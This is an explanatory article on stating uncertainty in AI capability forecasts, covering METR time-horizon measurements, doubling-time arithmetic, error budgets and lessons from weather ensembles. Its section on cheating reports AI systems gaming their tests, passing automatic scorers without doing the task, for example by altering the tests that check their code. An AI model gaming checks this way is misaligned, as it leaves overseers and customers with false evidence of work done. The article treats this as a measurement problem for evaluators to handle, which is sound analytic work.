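# Stating confidence in AI capability forecasts: measurement error and model disagreement

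## Two kinds of uncertainty in a capability forecast

A capability forecast is a dated or probabilistic claim about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, for example, that by the end of 2027 some AI system will have an even chance of finishing a programming job that takes a skilled person a month. Such a forecast needs a starting value (a measurement of what systems can do now), a rule for how that value changes, and a target. *Starting-state uncertainty* is uncertainty about how capable systems are now, including any dispute over how to calculate the starting value. *Model disagreement* is the difference between forecasts that rest on different assumptions about how capability will change. "Model" here means such a set of assumptions, not an AI system. If a forecaster publishes only a range of dates, readers can't tell which of the two produced it.

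### A forecast in one line

The time horizon, a widely used scale, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research non-profit, measures it by having AI systems attempt a suite of mostly software tasks and fitting a curve of success against the time people need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time a system can work unattended. A 50% horizon also does not mean an even chance on every task of that length. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

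The doubling time is the time in which the measured time horizon doubles. If it stays constant, the whole forecast fits on one line:

> date = today + doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm counts doublings. Eight hours is three doublings above one hour, so the wait is three doubling times. The formula also runs backwards, as METR's David Rein showed in September 2025 on a podcast about AI risk, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He started from a horizon of about two hours and a doubling time of seven months. Three halvings bring the horizon down to 15 minutes and take the calendar back 21 months, to December 2023. (Rein, doing the sum aloud, said the middle of 2023.)

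Starting-state uncertainty is uncertainty about the present horizon, while model disagreement is about the doubling time, or whether it is constant. The example assumes a present horizon of 16 hours, above which METR calls its measurements unreliable. The targets are the 167-hour workmonth and 2,000-hour workyear that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, uses in its projection. The doubling times are round numbers chosen for the example.

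| Present horizon | Doubling time | Wait for a workmonth | Wait for a workyear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 4 months | 13.5 months | 27.9 months |
| 8 hours | 4 months | 17.5 months | 31.9 months |
| 16 hours | 7 months | 23.7 months | 48.8 months |

Halving the present horizon adds one doubling time, here four months, to the wait, however far off the target is. Slowing the doubling time from four months to seven lengthens the wait by three quarters, which adds ten months for the workmonth target and 21 for the workyear. Starting-state uncertainty therefore matters most in forecasts of near targets, and model disagreement in forecasts of distant ones. An analyst can show this shift by giving each source's share of the variance.

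Other scales work the same way. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, gives each AI system a single score by statistically combining its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The ECI has no outside unit such as human hours, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes a score harder to interpret (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). A forecast on this scale has a present score, a rate in points per year and a target score.

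Two forecasts with different targets may not disagree, so the target needs to be specified before anyone compares dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives an example from a large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

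Forecasters often attach a confidence interval to the numbers that go into the formula. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the measurement, if the procedure's assumptions hold. The interval covers only the sources of error that the analyst allowed to vary. For its projection, *The Customer Is the Builder* resamples the list of AI systems 10,000 times and reports the 5th to 95th percentiles of the resulting dates. It states more plainly than most that these bands reflect variation across the selected systems and not uncertainty in METR's task sample. Such a band can be narrow even if the starting value is badly measured.

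"Confidence" can also mean how good the evidence behind a forecaster's probability is, and this sense matters for judging forecasts. The probability itself is called the likelihood. A forecaster can give an outcome a 70% likelihood and have low confidence in that figure.

### What weather forecasters learned

Meteorologists faced this distinction decades earlier. Slingo and Palmer (2011), in *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction*, trace it to Edward Lorenz, who showed in 1963 that minute changes to the starting conditions of a simple set of equations could change how the solution evolves. Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, and a single forecast doesn't show how much its result depends on the measurement. Forecasters responded by running ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same quantity made by varying the starting value, the model or both. Palmer (2018), in *The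 ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, believes that the British Met Office ran the first real-time ensemble based on numerical models of the atmosphere in November 1985, using seven estimates of the atmosphere taken 12 hours apart. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) followed in 1992. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, its ensemble has 51 runs, 50 of them with slightly altered starting conditions and models.

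Running one model from many different starting states shows how much the forecast depends on what the forecaster failed to measure. In October 1987 a BBC forecaster told viewers not to worry about a hurricane, hours before a storm caught southern England unprepared. He had only one forecast run, which gave no warning. Slingo and Palmer show 50 runs for the same days, each from slightly different starting conditions, and a substantial fraction of them develop the storm's deep low-pressure system.

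This exercise cannot reveal a fault in the model, because every run contains the same fault. The early ECMWF ensembles had this problem. Their ensemble spread, the distance between the forecasts in an ensemble, was too small by day seven outside the tropics and much too small by day three within them. Palmer recalls that his team could have enlarged the starting perturbations until the day-seven spread was right, but the spread would then have been too wide in the first days. The "fairly obvious" answer, he writes, was that the ensembles had no representation of model uncertainty. Capability forecasters face the same temptation when they have doubts about growth. If they widen the error bar on today's horizon to cover those doubts, the forecast will have the right width at only one date.

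Comparing different models exposes the assumptions that a single model holds fixed. Ziehmann's *Comparison of a single-model EPS with a multi-model ensemble* followed a period in which debate over starting perturbations had dominated research. But the set of models is often not chosen deliberately. Slingo and Palmer describe the collections behind climate projections as ensembles "of opportunity", typically 10 to 20 models that happened to be available and were not designed as a set to test the range of possible outcomes. Close agreement among them may mean that the answer is well determined, or that the modellers made the same choices.

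Comparing two weather centres' forecasts also mixes the sources of error, since each centre has its own model and its own estimate of the atmosphere's starting state. *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations* (Magnusson, Chen and colleagues, 2019) separated the two sources by running one model from the starting states of both ECMWF and its American counterpart, then comparing the results with each centre's own forecasts, every fifth day for a year. At five to seven days ahead, the starting state accounted for most of the difference in the typical size of the error. The model mattered most for the systematic error, the consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting* (2016) varies both by running each of several models from nine altered starting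 states. Capability forecasters can do the same swap with little effort by putting each analyst's estimate of the present horizon into the other's growth rule.

The analogy is limited because the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny starting error can grow until it ruins the forecast. In the date formula, halving the starting value moves the date by only one doubling time. In that respect, a long-range capability forecast looks more like a climate projection. According to Slingo and Palmer, the ocean's starting state matters little to climate projections beyond a decade or so, and the main source of uncertainty, apart from emissions, becomes how the models are formulated.

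### Where the boundary lies

When two analysts publish different dates for the same target, their forecasts can be rerun from the same present horizon to find the source of the difference. If the dates then agree, the analysts disagreed about the starting state. Any gap that remains is model disagreement.

Under this rule, even a dispute over a statistical model can count as starting-state uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's model assumes that a task's difficulty for AI systems rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems. Estimates for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes changed substantially, and some fell outside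 METR's 95% intervals. This is starting-state uncertainty because it concerns how capable those systems were when METR tested them. The fit does not use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian say that they do not challenge the observed exponential growth. The systems whose estimates changed most are well behind today's frontier, so the case is more useful for illustrating the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty than for correcting current forecasts.

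The choice of model can matter more at the 80% level. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a reanalysis by Moss that allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, and so separates success on a typical task from average success over all tasks. This changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten, which in the date formula is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at a four-month doubling time.

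*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) provides an example of model disagreement. According to the paper, METR first estimates a horizon for each AI system, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of those horizons against release dates. A straight line on that scale is exponential growth, and the paper disputes that growth is exponential. METR's response to such doubts is that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. It rejects a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling, because it has seen no sign of slowing. Two analysts could accept every horizon METR has published and still disagree about whether growth will flatten towards a ceiling.

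The two kinds of uncertainty overlap slightly. Leutbecher and Palmer (2008) caution that in weather forecasting, errors in the starting conditions and errors in the model are "not really separable", because estimating the starting conditions itself involves a forecast model. An ECMWF working group agreed, though it thought forecasters could still diagnose how much model error contributes. In capability forecasts, the overlap arises because analysts estimate the doubling time from past measurements. A *level error*, which multiplies all measurements by about the same factor, leaves the trend unchanged. A *trend error*, which grows or shrinks over time, changes the estimated rate of progress. An analyst who finds a trend error has to correct the present horizon and the doubling time together.

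### Errors that every forecast shares

A *shared error* is a mistake common to all members of an ensemble. Their spread cannot show it, so neither altering the starting value nor comparing models will catch it. Magnusson and colleagues found an example of how agreement can mislead. They checked all their forecasts against the Met Office's estimate of the atmosphere, so as not to favour any of the systems they were comparing. Every set of forecasts appeared to start out too low. The cause was a bias in the Met Office's own procedure, corrected in spring 2016, which comparing the forecasts with one another could not have revealed.

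Forecasts built on METR's data also share the same estimates of how long tasks take people. METR thinks these times probably overestimate what an expert needs, because the people it hires know less about the context than professionals who do equivalent work every day. If the times are double what they should be, every current horizon is also doubled, whichever curve the analyst fits and whichever growth rule they then apply. For a target horizon of one month of an experienced employee's work, each forecast date would be one doubling time too early, but the forecasts would appear to agree as closely as before.

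Agreement between methods counts only to the extent that the methods can fail independently. Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and projections from computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work), and they take this consistency as strengthening the signal. But they also say that all the methods share significant limitations, which should temper that conclusion.

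### What would reduce each kind

Better tests reduce uncertainty about what AI systems can do now. A laboratory can add longer tasks, time more people on each one and run each system more often. These improvements do not settle a disagreement about growth if the competing growth curves agree about the present, as an exponential and the early part of a logistic curve do. METR points out that fitting a logistic curve to early data alone lets small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. Sharing information does not necessarily help either. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. They argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, models or values.

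Model disagreement shrinks as evidence arrives on which the models made different predictions, and larger measurement error makes this take longer. In the earlier example, two analysts start from a horizon of 16 hours, and one expects it to double every four months while the other expects every seven. After seven months, the first expects about 54 hours and the second 32. If a measurement can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a result of 40 hours is consistent with both forecasts. The forecasts must differ by more than a factor of four to guarantee that a result will rule out at least one of them, which takes almost 19 months. Cutting the possible error to a factor of one and a half reduces the wait to about 11 months. In either case, the deciding measurement would fall between roughly 50 and 400 hours, far beyond the 16 hours at which METR's current tasks stop being reliable.

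## Estimating the error of a present capability measurement

METR's horizons have in the past had an error of about a factor of two in either direction, as in the example of the two analysts. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, gave that figure in a January 2026 clarification for METR. He said the error is larger for recent systems because the tests contain too few tasks that those systems fail. METR publishes its method and most of its data, so an analyst can trace the error from single test runs to the final range.

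### From pass rates to a horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks. Sixty-six of them take people a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and security tasks that run from a minute to about 30 hours, and five are day-long research engineering problems from a set called RE-Bench. Each AI system attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt passes or fails. In March 2026 METR set out how it turns these results into a horizon, in a note called *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. In slightly rearranged form, the success curve is:

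> probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person. METR fits the other two numbers, h and β, separately for each system. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for t gives the other common horizon:

> 80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

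If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes. Those values roughly reproduce METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic system that METR added to its chart in February 2026. With the same h and a steeper slope of β = 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours.

The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. METR sorts the tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks (such as crossword puzzles of different sizes) and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

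### Redrawing the tasks

METR calculates its 95% intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which treats the existing data as a stand-in for all the data METR might have collected. A computer draws families at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, fits the curve to the result, and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. The bootstrap draws families first because a system that solves one crossword will probably solve the next, so treating the two as independent evidence would make the interval too narrow.

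Kwa uses Claude Opus 4.5 to explain how to read the result. The model's horizon was first estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In 2.5% of redraws, the sample happens to favour harder tasks and the calculation gives less than 1 hour 49 minutes. Kwa writes that he has "no idea" whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Adding long tasks narrows the interval. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* release, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The interval's upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

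For Opus 4.6, the estimate is about 12 hours and the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower limit is smaller than it by a factor of 2.3. The interval extends further above the estimate because the suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the data contain very little evidence of how long tasks must be before the system fails. At a doubling time of four months, starting a forecast from 66 hours instead of 5.3 moves its date almost 15 months earlier. METR has since measured newer systems, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports further evaluations from November. Opus 4.6 is still the best case for studying the error because most of the checks in the March note use it.

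### What 14 tasks can show

The width of these intervals is easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose a system passes half of 14 tasks, the number of tasks of eight hours or more in METR's first suite. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

> √(0.5 × 0.5 / 14) = 0.134

or about 13 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 24% to 76%. With 31 tasks the standard error is 9 points.

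The slope of the curve determines how far an error in the success rate moves the time horizon. At a slope of 0.6, success near the 50% mark falls by only about 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles, so an error of 13 points moves the horizon by a factor of about 2.5. At a slope of 1, the same error would move it by a factor of 1.7. METR's real fit also uses shorter tasks, so this calculation does not exactly reproduce its intervals, but a shallow curve and a few dozen long tasks are enough to explain their width.

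Running the same tasks more often does little to reduce the standard error. Only about a third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon give mixed results. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of passing each of those on any attempt, going from one attempt to eight at each of the 14 tasks reduces the standard error from 13.4 to 11.2 points, and unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 10.9. Doubling the number of tasks, with eight attempts at each, reduces it to 8. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. When one system attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

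### One test or all tests like it

An interval of 11 points is right only if the analyst wants to know about tasks beyond the 14. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the exact questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions.

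In the 14-task example, with eight attempts at each task, the standard error of benchmark accuracy is under 3 points because the tasks are fixed and only the outcomes of the attempts vary. The same results give a standard error of 11 points for generalized accuracy. NIST's summary, *New Report*, shows the effect of this difference on the science test GPQA-Diamond, where some pairs of AI systems differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The textbook formula (the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions) gives valid intervals for the wider population, but they are wider than necessary for the fixed test.

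Splitting the variation also shows an evaluator whether to add questions or repeat existing ones. A group of systems averaged roughly 83% on two parts of another benchmark, one about reading simple tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the table problems, scores varied more from question to question, which calls for more questions. On the logic problems, the systems were less consistent when they repeated the same question, so extra attempts would help more there.

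METR's bootstrap resamples the tasks, so its intervals describe uncertainty about the wider population of tasks and are unsuited to questions about the suite itself. When METR moved its tests from one software platform, Vivaria, to another, Inspect, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 on the old tasks fell from 94 minutes (49 to 171) to 78 minutes (39 to 150). The intervals largely overlap, but when METR compared the two platforms task by task, o3 had scored significantly higher on Vivaria.

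Nobody has precisely defined the wider population of tasks, as Kwa concedes, and redrawing tasks from the existing suite can only simulate a new suite chosen in the same way. For example, when METR enlarged its suite, its horizon estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes, with an interval from 4.0 to 16.1, to 3.6 minutes, below the old lower limit. Most of the other new estimates stayed inside their old intervals, but the two suites share 155 tasks and, as Zhao points out, are not independent replications, so this is weaker confirmation than independent suites would give. METR believes that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

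### METR's error budget

Every redraw uses the same curve shape and the same listed human times. METR's March note estimates how much such choices matter, mostly by repeating the calculation with a reasonable alternative.

| Source of error | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on recent 80% horizons | In METR's interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way | no separate figure | yes |
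| Shape of the success curve | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher | no |
| Private tasks only | usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | lower for most systems | in part, as a choice of tasks |
| Noise in human task times | perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0–60% | perhaps 20% higher, possibly 0–50% | no |

METR considers the selection of tasks the most important of these. The shape of the curve matters because the logistic formula predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, and AI systems sometimes fail those. The fit penalizes a failure that it gave a one-in-a-thousand chance ten times as heavily as a failure it gave an even chance, which flattens the whole curve. A flatter curve puts the 50% point further out. METR demonstrated this by changing every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell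 from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

METR tried about ten other curves, including some that never predict more than 99.5% success and some with no fixed formula. Their horizon estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and 2 at the 80% level. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on that family from the other tasks. A logistic curve with one slope for all systems predicted best. Based on METR's other figures, that curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, which makes the published 12 hours look high.

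METR corrected a similar mistake on 3 March 2026. Its fit had penalized steep slopes, which raised the 50% horizons of strong systems and lowered those of weak ones. The correction cut recent values by up to 20%. This was a shared error, so bootstrapping could not have revealed it. It was also a trend error, because it widened the gap between old and new systems.

The test on private tasks addresses the possibility that a developer could have trained a system on the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Without them, Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would delay a forecast by three months at a four-month doubling time. The drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR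 suspects that the system is good at this type of problem, which involves optimising a piece of code or a model. If so, the drop shows that including or excluding a handful of tasks can move a frontier horizon by 40%.

These reductions overlap, so multiplying them would overstate their combined effect. Cutting 12 hours by 35%, then 40%, then 30% would leave 3.3 hours. When METR made the changes together, using only private tasks, correcting for noisy human times and trying four different curves, it got estimates between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. This range straddles the lower limit of the published interval, 5.3 hours (5 hours 18 minutes). METR's statement that reasonable choices generally stay inside the intervals therefore holds for the separate changes, but at best barely holds when they are combined.

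Nearly all of the corrections lower the 50% horizon of a frontier system. Widening the interval equally on both sides of 12 hours accounts for their size but not their direction, so it would be better to move the central estimate down first. A forecast that uses the 80% horizon needs a separate error budget, because the curve and the noise correction raise that horizon. Neither budget covers errors such as those from scoring attempts in which a system cheats.

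### Noisy human times and the SIMEX correction

METR is least sure about how long the tasks take people. When people completed a task under timed conditions, METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times. Otherwise, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help. According to METR's analysis, 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several timings reduces the noise, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

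Random errors in the listed task times do not cancel out. Tasks end up at the top of the list partly because someone overestimated their length, just as the largest measurements in any noisy set tend to be too large. A system that solves a task listed at 16 hours may have solved one that really takes ten, which makes its 50% horizon too high. The 80% horizon is more sensitive to underestimates, because a system that fails a hard task with too short a listed time appears to have failed an easy one.

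METR cannot remove the noise, but it can add more and see what happens. The method is called SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate". METR first estimated the size of the existing noise from tasks with several timings, or with both an estimate and a timing. It then created 200 altered copies of the data at each of several levels of additional noise, refitted the curve to each copy and drew a trend through the results. Following the trend backwards, past the real data to the point where the noise would be zero, gives the corrected horizon:

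> corrected horizon = measured horizon × e^(−g)

where g is the growth in the logarithm of the horizon for each added dose of noise equal to the existing one. For Opus 4.6 an extra dose raises the horizon by about 57% on average, so removing the existing dose lowers it by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

The weak point of SIMEX is the backward extrapolation, because all the simulated data have more noise than the real data and the trend has to be extended into a region with no data. The simulation results also vary widely. Adding one extra round of noise sometimes left the horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Inverting those results gives a downward correction of between 0 and 60%, the range in METR's budget. METR computed only single corrected values, without intervals, and warns readers not to anchor on them. The calculation also assumes that errors in different tasks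 are independent, so if METR's staff overestimate all long tasks by a similar factor, SIMEX will not detect this.

In a simpler check that avoids the extrapolation, METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, reasoning that several tasks surely take at least that long. This lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few absurdly long estimates cannot fully explain the high values. However, the cap would not correct a two-hour task listed as six hours.

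Some disputes about human times concern conventions more than noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 558 timed attempts at the longer tasks, of which only 286 succeeded. METR leaves failures out of its times because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours would lengthen the listed times. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would lengthen them by about 25%. Such choices mostly cause level errors. Kwa also passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham about a possible trend error. Because most long tasks have no human timing, a systematic mistake in their estimated lengths could distort how much progress appeared to accelerate in 2025.

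Analyses that reuse METR's data have the same problem. Jonas Moss says every interval in his reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, is too narrow because he treated the human times as known.

### Splines and item-response theory

In their October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian also took the human times as given. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined together, which can flatten or steepen but never turn downwards. All 26 systems share the same spline and the same slope.

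A further version adds item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. It gives each task its own difficulty, which human completion time predicts only roughly, and allows tasks in one family to be unusually hard or easy as a group. It also gives less weight to repeated attempts at the same task, since their results mostly agree. The model that Keller and colleagues recommend to evaluators has a similar purpose, and NIST notes that it produces narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data.

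Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on task families they had left out of the fit. Both versions of the curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The evidence for this improvement comes from the systems taken together. For most individual systems, the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

For the strongest systems, the straight line and the two new versions nearly coincide. This is consistent with METR's finding that the choice of curve matters most for Opus 4.6, because Nguyen and Fithian's straight-line version already gives all systems one slope, the choice that lowers Opus 4.6 to about 8 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also confirm that a shared slope predicts better than METR's separate slopes on all but one of their measures. An analyst who wants to make a single improvement to METR's method should probably use a shared slope.

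The reanalysis matters more for how to interpret a horizon. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their estimates of each system's ability without using human time in the last step. The results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the horizons from their reanalysis did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart may be tracking ability, with hours as an imperfect measure of it. There are no tasks longer than 30 hours to check how ability relates to hours. The curve could become flat or steep beyond that point, and a forecast of a workmonth-long horizon assumes that it does neither.

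### Comparing two systems

Critics complain that METR's intervals are too wide to separate systems that any user can tell apart. The *Time Horizon 1.1* figures seem to support this complaint. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. This interval overlaps with that of o3, which METR first measured eight months earlier and which has a horizon of 121 minutes, with an interval from 74 to 201.

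According to METR, measurement error affects comparisons between systems less because the systems attempt the same tasks. If the suite contains unusually easy four-hour tasks, the measured horizons of both systems are too high, but the ratio between them is less distorted. Kwa says only that the error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller", and he thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new system is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

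How much the shared tasks help depends on how closely the errors of the two systems move together. With both errors measured in doublings, the error of the comparison is

> √(a² + b² − 2rab)

where a and b are the distances from each estimate to the limit of its interval that faces the other system, and r is the correlation between the errors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Opus 4.5 is 1.4 doublings above o3. Even if the errors were unrelated, the error of the comparison would be about 1.2 doublings, so the difference is real despite the overlap. GPT-5, at 214 minutes, is a harder case. Opus 4.5 is only 0.6 doublings ahead of it, and the comparison would need a correlation of about 0.87 to establish that lead.

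Readers cannot work out the correlation from the published intervals, because METR resamples the tasks separately for each system. An analyst with the raw data can use the same tasks for both systems in each resample and build an interval from the ratios of their horizons. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends calculating the interval on the difference between systems in this way, because comparing them on the same items cancels the noise they share.

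The private-task test shows that errors do not always cancel between systems. Removing the public tasks changed most systems' estimates by 5–10%, but changed Opus 4.6's by 40%. Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one of the RE-Bench tasks and three quarters of its attempts at another, while Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at both, so the chance inclusion of those tasks favoured Opus 4.6 over Opus 4.5. METR's answer therefore works for systems that are far apart in capability, but the critics are right about frontier systems that are close together.

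## Errors that the published interval leaves out

METR's bootstrap interval shows how far a horizon might have moved if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind. It holds everything else fixed, including the rule for scoring an attempt, the length of the longest task, the version of the suite and the set-up in which the AI system works. Some of these choices move a forecast by more than the width of the interval, so a forecaster has to look for each one and record it separately.

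### Attempts in which the system cheats

An AI system cheats when it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task, for instance by altering the test that checks its code. After every evaluation, METR uses software and staff to flag suspicious attempts, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. An analyst can count a confirmed cheat as a failure because the system did not do the task, count it as a success because it passed the scorer, or exclude it.

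METR's June 2026 post gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the analyst counts cheating. METR does not regard the figures as robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, whereas the upper limit of the bootstrap interval for Opus 4.6 is about 12 times its lower limit. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will take more than 15 months to reach a workmonth (167 hours) from 11.3 hours, but only about five months from 71 hours. A horizon of 270 hours is already longer than a workmonth.

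The three values have an arithmetic mean of about 117 hours and a geometric mean of about 60. No rule for counting cheats produces either number, and more test runs would not make the three values agree, because they measure different things. Which value to use depends on what is being forecast. A forecast about work that a customer would accept needs a strict count, though that count may be somewhat low, since a system that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. The forecaster should list the values separately, state the counting rule and the number of affected attempts for each, and run the forecast once with each value.

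### Horizons beyond the longest tasks

"More than 270 hours" and METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview are both lower bounds. METR added an early version of that system to its chart in May 2026, with a warning about values above 16 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, had already pointed out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and that nobody could therefore tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

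Treating a lower bound as a measurement makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose that five systems appear four months apart with true horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, and that the suite cannot measure beyond 16 hours. An analyst who enters 4, 8, 16, 16 and 16 hours and fits a straight line to the logarithms gets a doubling time of eight months instead of four. The analyst may also take the last three points as support for a logistic curve, because they look like a plateau, even though the plateau comes from the suite's limit.

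Dropping the bounded systems still leaves the estimated trend too slow. Measurements contain noise, so a system near the ceiling stays in the data if its error happens to be downward and leaves if its error is upward.

Censored regression, a standard statistical method, uses the bound for what it is. An ordinary measurement supports trends that pass close to it. A lower bound supports any trend in proportion to the probability that the system's horizon exceeds the bound:

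> support from a bound of 16 hours = 1 − Φ((log₂ 16 − log₂ trend) / s)

Here "trend" is the horizon the trend predicts for the system's release date, s is the typical scatter of systems around the trend in doublings, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a scatter of one doubling, a trend that predicts 8 hours gets support of 0.16, one that predicts 32 hours gets 0.84, and one that predicts 128 hours gets 0.999. The bound therefore counts heavily against slow trends but hardly distinguishes between fast ones. In a data file, the entry should be "≥ 16 hours", with a separate column marking it as a bound so that software does not read it as 16.

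The 80% horizon reaches the task suite's ceiling later than the 50% horizon does. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads Mythos Preview's horizon from METR's 80% chart as about four hours, well within the range the suite can measure. A forecaster can therefore keep using the 80% series after the 50% series has reached the ceiling, as long as the forecast target is also set at the 80% level.

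### Links between test suites

METR replaced its first suite (1.0, with 170 tasks) with the current one (1.1, with 228) in January 2026, and re-measured 14 of its 33 systems. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public record on AI progress, examined whether the two suites measure on the same scale. For seven systems with values on both, Costa fitted a line:

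> log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If the slope β is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which is a level error. If β differs from 1, the factor depends on how capable the system is. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Since the release dates have not changed, the doubling time shrinks by a factor of about 1.2.

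The stretching is visible in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), where the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fall by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rise by 55% and 11%. The doubling time for systems since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite. Dividing by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR calculated on the new suite from a slightly different set of systems. Over five doublings, the difference between 165 and 131 days adds up to almost six months.

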